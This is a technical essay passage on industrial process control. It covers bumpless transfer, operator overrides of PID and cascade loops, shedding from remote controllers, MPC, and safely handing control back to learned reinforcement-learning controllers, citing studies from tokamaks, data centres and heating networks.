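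Setpoint tracking is dangerous because it erases the old target. An operator who expects the column to return to 90 °C may find an hour later that it has stayed at 85 °C and made poor product. An alarm that compares the temperature with the setpoint would not have sounded, because the two matched. A bad measurement makes things worse. Suppose the thermometer wrongly reads 60 °C when the operator returns the loop to automatic, so the setpoint becomes 60 °C. When a technician repairs the thermometer and the reading rises to 85 °C, the error becomes −25%, and the proportional term alone cuts steam by 50 points, slamming the valve shut.

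Keeping the old setpoint is better when the target comes from a product specification or a recipe and the override was brief. Hrankowsky thinks that in some packaged equipment the recipe fixes the setpoint, and starting or stopping the machine changes only the controller's mode. But when the loop returns to automatic, the valve immediately starts moving towards a target that may no longer suit the feed. An operator who expected "bumpless" to mean that nothing would happen may take the movement for a fault and put the loop straight back in manual.

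Either practice can work if the operator knows which one applies. The screen should show the setpoint that will take effect when the loop returns to automatic, preferably beside the old one. It could also show how fast the valve will start to move, K·e/Ti, which is 2% a minute in the example. Comparing the computed output with the operator's output is less useful, because good tracking makes them match whether or not automatic control would suit the process.

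### Who returns the loop, and when

Whoever is responsible for the loop at the time should release the override. If the override protects people working on the equipment, the operator also needs them to confirm that they have finished. A technician who has taken control at the valve should release it there, so that the control room does not move the valve while someone still has their hands on it.

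Before selecting automatic, the operator should check the following:

1. The reason for the override has gone, and no safety function is still holding the equipment shut.
2. The measurement is live and agrees with other evidence, such as a second thermometer.
3. The valve is where the screen shows it to be, and it moves when commanded.
4. The setpoint and output limits suit present conditions.

The operator should then watch the loop for at least a few integral times (about 15 minutes in the example), because a mistake in the setpoint may show up only as a slow drift. If a loop has spent months in manual, engineers should also check the tuning, because the process may have changed since the loop last ran in automatic.

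Opinions differ on whether a program should ever return a loop to automatic control by itself. The case for this is strongest when no person switched the loop to manual. If a controller drops to manual because its measurement failed for ten seconds, returning it to automatic once the signal is good again does not cancel anyone's decision. It also spares an operator from restoring dozens of loops by hand after a brief network fault. Even then, the program must not return the loop if the operator has entered a command in the meantime.

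Letting a program return a loop that an operator deliberately put in manual is much harder to defend because, as with cancelling overrides after a fixed time, someone may still be working on the valve. Bumpless transfer adds to the danger because the valve starts to move slowly, without a jump that the operator would notice. A program can safely run the checks it is able to run and tell the operator that the loop looks ready, but the operator should have to confirm the return.

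## Taking over one loop of a cascade

An operator who takes over one loop of a cascade also cuts off every loop above it. If the operator sets a column's steam valve by hand, the temperature controller can still calculate a steam flow, but nothing acts on the result. Smith (2010), in *Advanced Process Control*, requires that operators be able to take over any single output at any time without disrupting the other controls, and that no output jump when they give it back.

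### Three places to step in

In the column's cascade, the temperature controller is the primary and the steam-flow controller is the secondary. The operator can set the valve position, the steam flow or the temperature.

| The operator sets | Secondary (steam flow) | Primary (temperature) | What still runs automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| The valve position | Manual | Idle | Neither loop |
| The steam-flow setpoint | Automatic | Idle | The flow loop, which corrects for changes in steam pressure |
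| The temperature setpoint | Cascade | Automatic | Both loops |

Stepping in as high up the cascade as the fault allows is usually best. If the flow meter is wrong, the flow loop will move the valve in response to a false reading, so the operator has to set the valve directly. If only the thermometer is wrong, the operator can enter a steam flow setpoint and leave the flow loop to deal with pressure changes. If both instruments work but the temperature setpoint is unsuitable, entering a new one is enough. This is an override only if a supervisory controller had been choosing the setpoint. Otherwise, it is part of the operator's ordinary job.

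The operator can also set the steam flow by leaving the flow controller in cascade, putting the temperature controller in manual and entering the flow as the temperature controller's output. The effect on the column is much the same, but Smith finds that most operators prefer to enter the value at the flow controller.

### What happens to the idle primary

Suppose the column is at 86 °C, 4 °C below its setpoint. The temperature controller has a gain K of 0.5 tonnes of steam per hour (t/h) for each degree of error, and an integral time Ti of 10 minutes. Its integral term is 13 t/h, so its output is

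u = K·e + I = 0.5·4 + 13 = 15 t/h

The operator now puts the flow controller in manual and holds the flow at 12 t/h for an hour by adjusting the valve. The temperature error stays at 4 °C. Without protection, the primary's integral term grows by (0.5/10)·4 = 0.2 t/h every minute, or 12 t/h over the hour. The primary then calculates 27 t/h, which its output limit cuts to 25. If the operator then reconnects the loops, the flow setpoint jumps from 12 to 25 t/h and the steam flow more than doubles. If 15 t/h is enough to hold 90 °C, the column would have to run 4 °C too hot for 50 minutes to remove the surplus of 10 t/h.

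Two kinds of protection prevent this, but they give different answers:

| Protection | Integral term after an hour | Flow the primary calculates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 t/h | 27 t/h, cut to 25 |
| External reset from the measured flow | 12 t/h | 14 t/h |
| Initialization to the secondary's value | 10 t/h | 12 t/h |

Shinskey recommends external reset, with the secondary's measurement (here, the steam flow) as the feedback signal. An hour is six integral times, so the integral term has settled at the measured 12 t/h. The primary adds its proportional term of 2 t/h, for a total of 14 t/h.

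Initialization sets the whole output to 12 t/h and subtracts 2 to get the integral term, 10 t/h. The two methods therefore differ by K·e, and they would agree if the column were at its setpoint. After reconnection, the integral term rises at 0.2 t/h per minute under either method while the error lasts, so initialization reaches 14 t/h ten minutes later, a delay of one integral time.

Starting at 14 t/h warms the column sooner, which is useful if the reason for the override has gone, but starting at 12 t/h disturbs other users of the steam less. Endress+Hauser's *ControlCare Application Designer* (2010), a manual for Fieldbus equipment, describes a controller that offers a similar choice. Its "Bumpless" setting starts from the last manual value, and "Last + proportional" adds the proportional term to that value.

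### When nobody has taken over but the valve is fully open

A primary can also wind up while both loops are in their normal modes. Smith simulates a reactor whose primary holds the reactor temperature at 150 °F by setting the temperature of the cooling jacket around it. The feed rises from 85 to 90 pounds a minute for half an hour, and even with the cooling valve fully open the reactor settles at 151.6 °F. The primary has no windup protection, so it keeps lowering the jacket setpoint, to 77.5 °F, although the jacket cannot cool below 87.6 °F. When the feed drops back, the valve stays fully open for about 20 minutes while the primary unwinds, and the reactor cools to 148.3 °F.

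External reset helps here, but initialization tied to the secondary's mode does not, because the secondary is still in cascade. With external reset, the integral term settles at the measured 87.6 °F, the proportional term subtracts 3.2 °F, and the jacket setpoint stops at 84.4 °F. The reactor then dips only to 149.3 °F. The proportional offset caused a 2 t/h jump in the steam example, but in the reactor it helps by keeping the cooling valve fully open while the reactor is too hot.

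Smith's configuration for the reactor uses initialization when an operator takes over the secondary and external reset when the secondary reaches a limit. Using both is a sound default. Systems without external reset can instead signal the primary when the secondary reaches its upper or lower limit, and the primary then stops integrating in that direction.

Smith notes that in an ordinary cascade it does not matter if the inner loop settles slightly off its setpoint, because the outer loop's integral action makes up the difference. With external reset, the mismatch would leave the temperature off its setpoint too, just as a valve-position signal that reads low does in a single loop. Shinskey therefore insists that the inner loop have integral action of its own.

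The signal fed back to the primary controller must also reverse any arithmetic between the two controllers. Suppose the primary calculates steam per tonne of feed, and a multiplier turns this into a flow setpoint. With 40 t/h of feed, an output of 0.3 gives 12 t/h of steam, so the feedback signal must be 12/40 = 0.3. If an engineer feeds back the 12 directly, the integral term moves toward a value forty times too large.

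The feedback signal must also be up to date. In a book of tips for automation engineers, McMillan and Vegas recommend that it update at least twice as often as the controller runs.

### How the loops disconnect and reconnect

Initialization needs signals in both directions, since the primary has to know that the secondary is not using its output. A function-block definition published by Holobloc sets out the exchange in detail. On the column, it would go as follows:

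1. The operator puts the flow controller in manual. The flow controller sends the temperature controller an initialization request, which means that it cannot accept a setpoint.
2. The temperature controller suspends its formula. If a composition controller sets its setpoint, it passes the request up, and the composition controller suspends its formula as well.
3. During the override, the flow controller can keep sending back a value for the temperature controller's output to follow. This is the back-calculated value, normally the flow controller's own setpoint.
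4. The operator returns the flow controller to automatic, so that it holds 12 t/h by itself, and then selects cascade.
5. The flow controller sends the back-calculated value again. The temperature controller stores it as its output and returns a confirmation.
6. Only then does the flow controller withdraw its request and start accepting setpoints. The temperature controller resumes its formula and repeats the last two steps with the composition controller.

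Without the confirmation, the flow controller could switch to cascade before the temperature controller had updated its output, and would briefly receive an old setpoint.

The loops reconnect from the inside out because each one acts through the loop beneath it. A composition controller that resumed first would change the setpoint of an idle temperature controller, and could wind up in turn. Working outwards also lets the operator check each loop before reconnecting the next. If the flow loop cannot hold a steady 12 t/h in automatic, there is no point in letting the temperature controller move the flow setpoint.

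Selecting cascade on the flow controller can restart several controllers. The temperature and composition controllers may have stayed nominally in automatic during the override, so they resume without a separate command. This is convenient and doesn't cancel anyone's decision, because nobody took those loops over, but the operator should check their setpoints before selecting cascade.

The screen has to make it obvious when the primary is idle. In most systems, according to Smith, the primary's mode can still read "automatic" while its output follows the secondary. An operator could easily conclude that the column's temperature is under control. If the operator types in a new output for the primary, the tracking logic overwrites it at once.

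### Three implementations

In Fieldbus, the feedback link carries a value and a status from the secondary's back-calculation output to the primary's back-calculation input. If the status is "Not Invited" or "Initialization Request", the primary enters initialization manual, a mode nobody can select directly, and its output follows the value. The primary's target mode remains automatic, so an operator can tell that the controller is idle from a screen that shows both target and actual modes. ManualsLib's *Measured-value Tracking*, from the manual for a Fieldbus device, confirms that switching the secondary from cascade to automatic is enough to open the cascade and stop the primary's control action.

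The primary also enters initialization manual if the status is bad, as when the return link fails. A communication fault can therefore stop temperature control even when nobody has taken over the loop. NI describes how an engineer can bypass cascade initialization by leaving the input unconnected and setting its status by hand. This keeps the fault from stopping control, but the primary then gets no signal when an operator takes over the secondary.

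Rockwell Automation's *Primary Loop Control* describes an output on the secondary loop, called InitPrimary, that turns on whenever the secondary is outside cascade or ratio mode or is being initialized from below. An engineer connects InitPrimary to the primary loop's initialization request. A second connection carries the secondary's setpoint, which becomes the primary's output.

Mitsubishi's version, described in ManualsLib's *Tracking*, copies the secondary's setpoint into the primary's output whenever the secondary is not in cascade. The engineer has to connect a tracking link and change three settings in the secondary. The controller lets an operator go from manual to cascade only through automatic. The primary's output limits do not apply while it is tracking. If the limit is 25 t/h and the operator sets a flow of 27 t/h, the primary's output can follow it to 27, and would presumably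 drop to 25 when the cascade closes.

All three systems normally send back the secondary's setpoint, which can be out of date when the operator is moving the valve by hand. In the example, the flow setpoint was 15 t/h at takeover. If it stays there while the operator holds the flow at 12, the primary initializes to 15, and the flow loop raises the flow to 15 as soon as the operator selects automatic. Fieldbus has two options for this. Setpoint tracking on the secondary in manual solves both problems, while sending back the measured flow instead of the setpoint corrects only the primary.

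Setpoint tracking on the primary can cause an unwelcome setpoint change if it is active during initialization manual. In the example, an operator who adjusted only the steam valve would find that the temperature setpoint had changed from 90 to 86 °C.

### When a remote computer goes silent

The controller at the top of a cascade may run on a separate computer, as an MPC or a learned controller often does. If that computer crashes or loses its connection, the loop below should not keep following the last setpoint it received indefinitely. Shedding prevents this by switching the loop to a simpler mode.

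In the Endress+Hauser system, an engineer sets a time limit for the remote value. If no new value arrives in time, or one arrives marked as bad, the loop sheds, meaning it leaves its remote mode. The manual's example uses a limit of 200 milliseconds, and a limit of zero turns shedding off. The limit has to suit how often the computer sends commands. The learned controller on the research factory's heating network issued commands every 180 seconds, so a loop with a 200-millisecond limit would shed between commands unless some program kept resending the last one. But if that program runs separately, it might keep resending after the learned controller had crashed, and the loop would never shed.

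The engineer also chooses whether the loop sheds to automatic, to manual, to the mode retained from before, or to the next suitable mode that its settings permit. Automatic is usually better than manual when only the computer has failed, because the loop's own sensor and valve still work. In manual, the valve would stay in one position while the steam pressure changed.

A block that sheds to the next permitted mode can end up in cascade. GE Energy's *FVP 110 Fieldbus Valve Positioner Manual* explains that the block drops to cascade, automatic or manual, whichever of the permitted modes has the lowest priority. Suppose a learned controller normally writes the steam-flow setpoint, and the old temperature controller is still connected as a primary. If the learned controller stops writing, the flow loop can return to the temperature controller, passing briefly through automatic while the temperature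 controller initializes. The loop then falls back to conventional control, as CISA and its partners recommend, without waiting for an operator to notice the failure.

A loop that sheds to automatic needs a setpoint. Smith describes systems that continually copy the remote setpoint into the local one, so the loop continues from the last value it received. In Endress+Hauser's configuration example, the engineer instead stores a setpoint for safe operation. Keeping the last value avoids a sudden change, but that value may be a bad command the computer sent just before it crashed. A stored value is more predictable, but switching to it can disturb a healthy process, so the loop should ramp towards it.

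Each shedding option has two versions, which differ in what the loop does when the computer recovers. With "normal return", the loop goes back to its remote mode once the computer completes the initialization exchange. With "no return", it stays in the mode it shed to until someone selects the remote mode again.

Automatic return is riskier after a crash than after a brief network fault, because the exchange confirms that the computer is communicating and has picked up the loop's current value, but not that the program has reloaded the right model or is receiving live measurements. An intermittent fault can also switch the loop back and forth between controllers. A plant could combine the two approaches by choosing automatic return but programming the computer to complete the exchange after a restart only once an operator approves.

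Endress+Hauser's descriptions don't make fully clear whether automatic return would preserve an override that began during the outage. In "Shed to Manual, Normal return", the shedding logic changes the loop's target mode to manual and later changes it back. If an operator selects manual in the meantime, the target is already manual, so the selection might not prevent the return. Before relying on the override to hold, engineers should break the connection, select manual, restore the connection and check that the loop stays in manual.

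### How model predictive control drops a variable

According to Smith, an MPC typically runs once a minute, compared with once a second for the regulatory loops, and picks the set of moves that minimises the sum of the squared predicted errors. When an operator takes over one of its outputs, the MPC can keep using the others, but it has to treat that output as fixed and solve the problem again.

This example uses invented numbers and considers only the final effect of each move. An MPC controls a lower and an upper temperature in the column using steam and reflux, the condensed liquid that runs back in at the top. One extra t/h of steam raises the lower temperature by 2 °C and the upper by 1 °C. One extra t/h of reflux reduces them by 1 °C and 2 °C respectively. The lower temperature is 3 °C below its setpoint and the upper is at its setpoint. The MPC can fully correct this by adding 2 t/h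 of steam and 1 t/h of reflux.

Now the operator takes the steam loop and holds the flow where it is. The MPC can change only the reflux:

| Change in reflux | Lower error | Upper error | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 °C | 0 °C | 9 |
| +1 t/h, as originally planned | 4 °C | 2 °C | 20 |
| −0.6 t/h, after solving again | 2.4 °C | −1.2 °C | 7.2 |

Finishing the old plan would be worse than doing nothing, because the extra reflux made sense only alongside the extra steam. The new solution cuts reflux instead. One flow still cannot meet both targets, so the engineers' priorities now matter more. Smith notes that keeping a variable on the safe side of a limit is usually more important than keeping the others near their setpoints. Cutting reflux also warms the column, which may be the opposite of what the operator wanted.

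The MPC must base its predictions on the moves that actually took place. If it recorded its planned 2 t/h of steam as delivered, it would predict rises of 4 °C in the lower temperature and 2 °C in the upper, and neither would occur. Feeding the actual flow into the model serves the same purpose as tracking in a PID controller. It lets the MPC calculate its next move from the actual flow when the operator returns the steam loop.

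That first move may still be large. In one of Smith's reactor simulations, raising the setpoint by 5 °F led an MPC to cut the cooling water from 108.8 to 13 pounds a minute in a single step. Engineers can prevent such jumps by adding a penalty for large moves to the sum that the MPC minimises, but the MPC then responds more slowly to real disturbances.

Smith thinks commercial MPC packages succeeded partly because they handle individual takeovers well. Designs that split the optimisation between several controllers need an extra mechanism for this. *Fixed-point Based Hierarchical MPC Control Design For a Cryogenic Refrigerator* (Alamir, Bonnay and colleagues, 2017) describes one for a research refrigerator in Grenoble that cools with liquid helium. Two local MPCs run two strongly linked parts of the machine, and a coordinator sends them setpoints. The coordinator does not have their internal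 models, so it exchanges predictions with them until the predictions agree. If an operator fixes the setpoint of one part, the coordinator takes it as a constraint and optimises the rest. If the operator holds a single actuator, the coordinator treats the operator as an additional part of the system. The paper's stability proof does not cover limits on the variables, though real valves always have them.

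### One primary with several secondaries

Standard examples usually show one secondary controller for each primary. Kerina, an engineer writing on an Emerson user forum, asked about a level controller with up to ten flow controllers beneath it. Operators choose which ones to connect, perhaps five of the ten. Kerina could find anti-windup examples only for one primary with one secondary.

A primary controller with several secondaries should go idle only when none of them is left in cascade. If the logic for a single pair were applied unchanged, a request from any one flow controller could initialize the primary, and an operator who took manual control of one flow would stop level control for the whole tank.

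When an operator takes over some of the secondaries, the primary has to account for them while it controls the rest. Suppose five flow controllers each draw 20 t/h from the tank, and the operator holds one of them at 12. If the primary initially sends the other four the same setpoint as before, the total falls to 92 t/h and the level rises until integral action has raised each of them to 22. The level loop also becomes weaker, since a change of 1 t/h in its output now moves the total by 4 t/h instead of 5.

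It is better for the primary to calculate the total flow. The system then subtracts the flow from the manual loops and divides the remainder among the loops still in cascade, so each of the four immediately gets (100 − 12)/4 = 22 t/h. The level loop's gain stays the same however many secondaries the operator takes over, as long as the others have not reached their limits. The drawback is that the other four loops make up for the operator's cut, which is wrong if the operator wanted less to leave the tank.

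External reset must then use the sum of all five measured flows, including the manual one. Here that is 4·22 + 12 = 100 t/h, which matches the primary's output, as Shinskey's rule requires. McMillan and Vegas similarly say that when a controller switches between several valves or flow loops, the feedback must come from the ones in use. The primary should stop raising its output only when every flow controller still in cascade has reached its upper limit. If only one has, the others can make up the shortfall.

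Returning the fifth loop also takes some care, because an equal share would be 20 t/h, and its setpoint would jump from 12 to 20 while the other four dropped from 22 to 20. The system can avoid these jumps by adding a temporary offset of −10 t/h to the returning loop's share. Its setpoint then starts at 22 − 10 = 12 t/h, the other four stay at 22, and all five move smoothly to 20 as the offset fades to zero.

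## Taking over from a learned controller and handing back to it

An operator takes over from a learned controller the same way as from any other, but handing control back is harder. A smooth return to a PID controller depends on resetting its integral term, but a trained policy, the function that turns measurements into actions, may not have one.

### A jump with nothing to reset

Suppose a learned controller drives the column's steam valve directly. The operator holds the valve at 40% for 20 minutes, then hands control back with the column at 85 °C and the setpoint at 90 °C. The controller calculates 62% from these measurements, and the valve jumps by 22 percentage points. The controller's output depends on thousands of fixed weights, and changing them to prevent the jump would also alter its behaviour in every other situation.

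This jump is not windup, because a policy that depends only on current measurements does not change during the override. It would have calculated 62% whenever the column was in this state, and that may be a good choice if there is steam to spare. But such a policy lacks the integral action that removes a lasting error. *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (Tracey, Michi and colleagues, 2023) attributes a bias in earlier learned controllers to this lack of integral action. Those controllers ran a tokamak, a fusion device that confines hot plasma with magnets, and left the plasma's electric current noticeably off target.

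Tracey and colleagues gave the network an extra input, the average error since the start of the run. This greatly reduced the bias in simulation, but the input can drift during an override. A plain average never exceeds the largest error, which limits the drift, but it responds more slowly the longer the run lasts. That hardly matters on their tokamak, where the policy is in control for about a second. On a column that has spent ten hours at its setpoint, a 20-minute override at 5 °C too cold moves the average by only 0.16 °C, so the input no longer acts like an integral term. An average that favours recent errors would stay responsive, but with a time constant of 10 minutes it would reach 4.3 °C by the end of the override.

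Such an input is harder to reset than an integral term, whose formula has exactly one solution. A network might output 40% at several values of the average error, or at none within the range that training covered. Clearing the average is simpler and matches the start of each training run, when no error has accumulated, but the valve can still jump.

### A memory of the wrong history

Some policies carry information forward from one step to the next. *A Safe and Efficient Control Strategy for a Weakly Instrumented Wheeled Loader* (2026) describes one, an LSTM network that controls the speed of a real loader. When the speed command rose and fell every 12.6 seconds, the loader followed about 1.3 seconds late, compared with 3.8 seconds under a PID controller.

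If a program freezes this kind of memory when the operator takes over, the memory still holds the column's state from 20 minutes earlier when control returns. If the network keeps running instead, its memory fills with results that do not match its commands. It has been calculating a valve opening of 62% while the valve has stood at 40% and the column has stayed cold. A network trained only on the results of its own actions might respond as though steam pressure had dropped, and open the valve further.

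Designers have had other reasons to avoid memory. Tracey and colleagues thought networks with memory were more likely to fit the quirks of the simulator. Weber, Schenke and Wallscheid (2022), in *Steady-State Error Compensation in Reference Tracking and Disturbance Rejection Problems*, called them hardly compatible with the leading training methods. Judging by the loader, this obstacle seems to have shrunk, so stale memories may become a more common problem.

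### A plant outside the training range

Operators tend to step in during disturbances, so they may hand back a column that is colder, fuller or fed differently than in any training run. Tracey and colleagues measured how a policy performs in unfamiliar conditions. They took one trained for a particular plasma position and moved the target downwards in simulation without retraining the policy.

| Shift of the target | Reward (maximum 100) | Error in plasma shape |
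|---|---|---|
| None | 98.5 | 0.67 cm |
| 2 cm | 97.3 | 0.78 cm |
| 10 cm | 84.7 | 3.4 cm |
| 20 cm | 33.5 | 4.9 cm |

A small departure costs almost nothing, so a hand-back test close to normal conditions could easily miss the problem.

A similar decline has occurred on real equipment. Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, let a learned controller take over from PID in more than ten plasma discharges on a Chinese machine. For seven of these discharges, they compared the last tenth of a second under PID with the first tenth under the policy. The average error was typically 1 to 5 mm for both, and the policy used less voltage every time. In one discharge the plasma current then began to fall, and the plasma drifted and oscillated under the unchanged policy. Training runs had also ended once the plasma was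 5 cm from its target, so the policy had never practised recovering from further away.

The ordinary controller took over again at the end of each test window. In the discharge just described, the plasma then moved a long way, but Xing and colleagues did not score this movement because it fell outside the window. That is reasonable in a test of the policy, but a test of overrides would have to score what happens just after a handover.

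The plant can also change during an override while every reading stays in its usual range. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a chiller whose thermometer read 2 °F higher than the one on the building's main supply pipe. The learned controller compensated by setting the chiller to 47 °F, which kept the supply at its limit of 45 °F. If a technician had corrected the chiller's thermometer during an override, the same setting would have made the supply 2 °F too warm when the controller took over again. The team retrained the controller daily, so the error would probably have faded, but not before the first few actions.

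### Starting from the operator's value

One remedy is for the policy to choose a change in valve position instead of the position itself. If a program limits each change to 2 percentage points, the first step after the policy regains control takes the valve from 40% to at most 42%, and reaching 62% takes at least eleven steps. The program must add each change to the last position applied to the valve, because adding it to the policy's last command would bring back the jump. As with bumpless transfer in a PID loop, the valve may still end up somewhere the operator did not want.

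Luo and colleagues used a version of this at two real sites. Every five minutes, their program considered settings a step above or below the previous ones. Most of the steps were small, but the program could also choose from a few large ones. They limited the options this way to shorten the search for good settings.

A robot arm provides a more direct test, because a person repeatedly takes it over and hands it back. In *PAKT*, Johannsmeier and Narang (2026) trained an arm to fit computer parts such as memory modules. The policy's commands are small movements from the arm's measured position. Holding down a button pauses the policy, resets the arm's reference to its measured position and lets the person guide the arm. When the person lets go, the policy starts from wherever the arm is. Johannsmeier and Narang note that the reset makes the command less abrupt but does not guarantee a limit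 on the force.

Weber and colleagues restored an integral term by placing it outside the network. The network has two outputs for each actuator. A program keeps a running total of the second output and adds it to the first, and the actuator receives the sum. When the sum exceeds a limit, a correction reduces the running total, much like anti-windup in a PID controller. In simulations of a power inverter and an electric motor, this cut the lasting error by up to 52%. The design was meant to improve accuracy, but it also lets engineers reset the running total when they hand control back to the network. If the first output is 12% when the column's loop returns to the network, setting the running total to 28% keeps the valve at 40%.

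Another option is to give the policy the applied value as an input and penalise large moves in training. The learned controller on Lademann and colleagues' heating network receives the on/off state of each heat producer and the running time of the combined heat and power units. A separate rule makes each of these units run for at least three hours. If an operator has just started one, the controller should therefore leave it on, provided the program counts the three hours from the actual start and not from its own last command.

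Giving the policy the previous valve position as an input does not guarantee a smooth handback from the operator. If the policy always set that position during training, it may never have encountered a valve at 40% with a cold column. Some training runs should therefore start from arbitrary valve positions, and the plant should still limit how fast the valve can move.

A timed blend limits the speed directly:

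u = (1 − w)·40 + w·62

If w rises from 0 to 1 over ten minutes, the valve opens by 2.2 points a minute. The method is simple, but the operator's 40% may be out of date before the blend is over, so blending from a working PID controller is better. Equipment that can only be on or off cannot follow a blend. While w is small, the policy has little effect on the process, and its memory and accumulated error can drift as they do in manual control.

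Researchers have used gradual transfers of control mainly in training. *Towards Physically Safe Reinforcement Learning under Supervision* (2019) combines the commands of an existing controller and a learned one, starting with nearly all the weight on the existing controller. *An Agency-Transferring Model-Free Policy Enhancement Technique* (2026) shifts authority to the learned controller as it improves, until the network runs alone. Neither method was designed for a plant where an operator may take back control at any time.

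### Rebuilding the memory and checking the state

Before control returns to the policy, a program can refresh the policy's memory by running the last half hour of measurements through the network and discarding the outputs. The replay should include the valve positions the operator applied. Training should also include periods when something other than the policy moved the valve. Otherwise, even an accurate replay will differ from what the policy saw in training. This remedy is plausible but needs testing, because the trials on the loader compared complete runs under different controllers and do not show how the policy's memory would behave after a takeover.

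Before returning the loop to the learned controller, the program should also check that the plant is in a state that training covered. Checking each measurement separately is not enough, because training may have included column temperatures of 85 °C and feeds of 50 tonnes an hour but never both at once.

Luo and colleagues trained ten networks on the same data, each with different starting weights and the data in a different order, and used disagreement between them as a warning. The networks' predictions tend to agree where data are plentiful and spread out where data are sparse. The program added the spread to the average prediction and compared the total with a limit. With a limit of 45 °F, an action predicted to give 44 °F passes if the spread is 0.5 °F but fails if it is 2 °F. If no action passed, the building's ordinary rules took over.

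This check ran on real equipment, but ten networks trained on the same data can all make the same mistake. In 5% of its decisions, the program also tried promising actions that the networks disagreed about, because the results would improve later training. Engineers should turn off these experiments for a while after a hand-back.

A check that is too strict can keep the loop in manual control. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) uses one policy to swing a laboratory pendulum upright on a moving cart and another to balance it. The first rule for switching between them, based on a calculated safe region, was too restrictive. The pendulum typically took 15 to 40 seconds to get upright, but in one run it swung for 200 seconds without entering the switching region.

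A learned controller still needs a check each time it takes back control, even if it passed statistical approval before deployment. In simulated tests, *DEPLOY-RL* wrongly approved controllers at a rate of 4.4% and reached a decision in 88.6% of cases. Its guarantees do not yet cover processes where each reading depends on earlier ones, which includes most plants in the minutes after an override.

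### Keeping a conventional controller

The most practical remedy is to keep a conventional PID controller available and return the loop to it first. The operator makes an ordinary bumpless transfer to PID, lets the column settle, and then selects the learned controller. By then the column is more likely to be in a state that training covered, and the learned controller's output is likely to be closer to the current valve position.

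The conventional controller can also keep running underneath the policy, as it does on Lademann and colleagues' heating network and at both of Luo and colleagues' sites. A limit on how fast the policy can change the setpoints would then make any jump more gradual.

Bloor, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes*, put the PID formula inside the policy, so a neural network chooses the gains and the formula calculates the action. On a simulated reactor, this controller followed setpoints outside the training range better than an ordinary learned controller. Its integral term can be reset for a smooth return from manual control, but the network can still make the output jump by changing the gains. In the usual formula, the gain K multiplies both the current error and the accumulated error. If the valve is at 40% and the network raises K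 from 2 to 3, the output jumps to 60%.

Engineers can also use learning only to tune a controller. *Optimal PID and Antiwindup Control Design as a Reinforcement Learning Problem* (2020) uses reinforcement learning to tune a PID controller that already has anti-windup feedback, so engineers can hand the loop back to it with ordinary tracking.

A conventional controller can also serve as a fallback. In *Stability-Preserving Automatic Tuning of PID Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a baseline PID controller takes over when the learned controller's performance crosses a threshold. The paper proves that the process then settles if the baseline controller is stable and remains in control. The proof does not cover a later return to the learned controller. This matters because switching between two controllers can make a loop unstable even if each is stable by itself, as *Reinforcement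 Learning based Design of Linear Fixed Structure Controllers* (2020) points out. Badly designed switching can also cause rapid oscillation and wear out the actuator, according to the pendulum study. Requiring a minimum time in each mode would help, as would a stricter condition for returning to the learned controller than for leaving it.

On the heating network, the learned controller automatically takes over again from the old rules once the buffer tank's temperature is back inside its permitted range, which is 45 to 85 °C during production. It therefore resumes at the edge of the range, close to where control had just failed. Requiring the tank to reach 50 °C first would give the controller more room.

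In simulation, this learned controller cut operating costs from 8.8 to 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour. Over three days on the real network, operating costs were 8.6 cents with the learned controller and 8.3 cents with the old rules, and the shortfall in supply temperature was 3.5 °C with the learned controller and 1.1 °C with the old rules. Lademann and colleagues attribute this gap mainly to differences between the simulator and the real network. They also note that nobody can choose the starting state of a real run, whereas training drew the tank temperatures from preset ranges. The same difficulty arises every time control is handed back to a learned controller.

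The table shows where researchers have tried each remedy. Most of these trials measured how well the controller ran the process, not how smoothly it resumed after a person had taken over.

| Remedy | Where tried | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Actions as changes from the last applied value | Real cooling systems (Luo and colleagues), real robot arm (Johannsmeier and Narang) | Slows the move without changing where it ends |
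| Running total added to the output | Simulation (Weber and colleagues) | Someone must reset the total on return |
| State of the equipment as an input | Real heating network (Lademann and colleagues) | Does not rule out a jump |
| Timed blend | Training methods | Cannot handle on/off equipment |
| Replay of recent measurements | Needs testing | Depends on suitable training histories |
| Check on the training range | Real cooling systems (Luo and colleagues) | Networks can agree and still be wrong |
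| PID formula inside the policy | Simulation (Bloor and colleagues) | Changing gains can cause a jump |
| Conventional controller underneath or on standby | Real heating network, cooling systems and tokamak | Repeated switching can destabilise the loop |

### Google's data centres and the Trane trials

Google was an early user of learned control on working equipment. In 2016, it and its AI company DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings for data centres. Operators entered the settings by hand, which they found too much work. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that by 2018 a new version was applying its settings directly in several data centres.

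Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards for an AI control system. The system discards actions in which it has low confidence, checks the rest against operators' limits both in the cloud and on site, and monitors the results continuously. If it breaks a limit, control passes automatically to a neutral state, with a smooth transfer to prevent sudden changes. The cloud and the site stay in constant contact, and conventional on-site rules serve as a backup. An operator can leave AI control at any time, and the operator's commands override the system's. Gamble and Gao call the transfer to the on-site rules seamless but give no measurements of it.

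In later trials with Trane, a maker of building-control systems, a learned controller took turns with Trane's rule-based controller for three months at each of two sites, usually switching every day. One site was a university, and the other combined shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The learned controller chose up to twelve settings every five minutes, including water temperatures and the number of pumps. Luo and colleagues compared hours with similar weather and cooling demand, and found that the learned controller used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other.

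Taking control from the AI was easier than giving it back. The site accepted the AI's settings only after an operator turned on a switch. Control returned to the rules automatically if the AI broke a limit by too much or could find no permitted action, and Trane or the AI team could also disable the AI by hand. After a manual shutdown, someone at Trane had to turn the switch on again. This arrangement suits a learned controller well because a person can check the state of the plant before the AI resumes control.

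Luo and colleagues excluded the two hours after each handover from their comparison, so that one controller's effects would not be counted as the other's. That was right for measuring energy savings, but those hours would be the most useful part of the data for studying hand-back. Three months of daily changes amounts to roughly 90 handovers per site, about half of them to the AI. But these were scheduled changes between two working controllers, so even if the AI resumed smoothly every time, they would not show how it resumes after an operator has stepped in during a fault.

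### The ENEOS column

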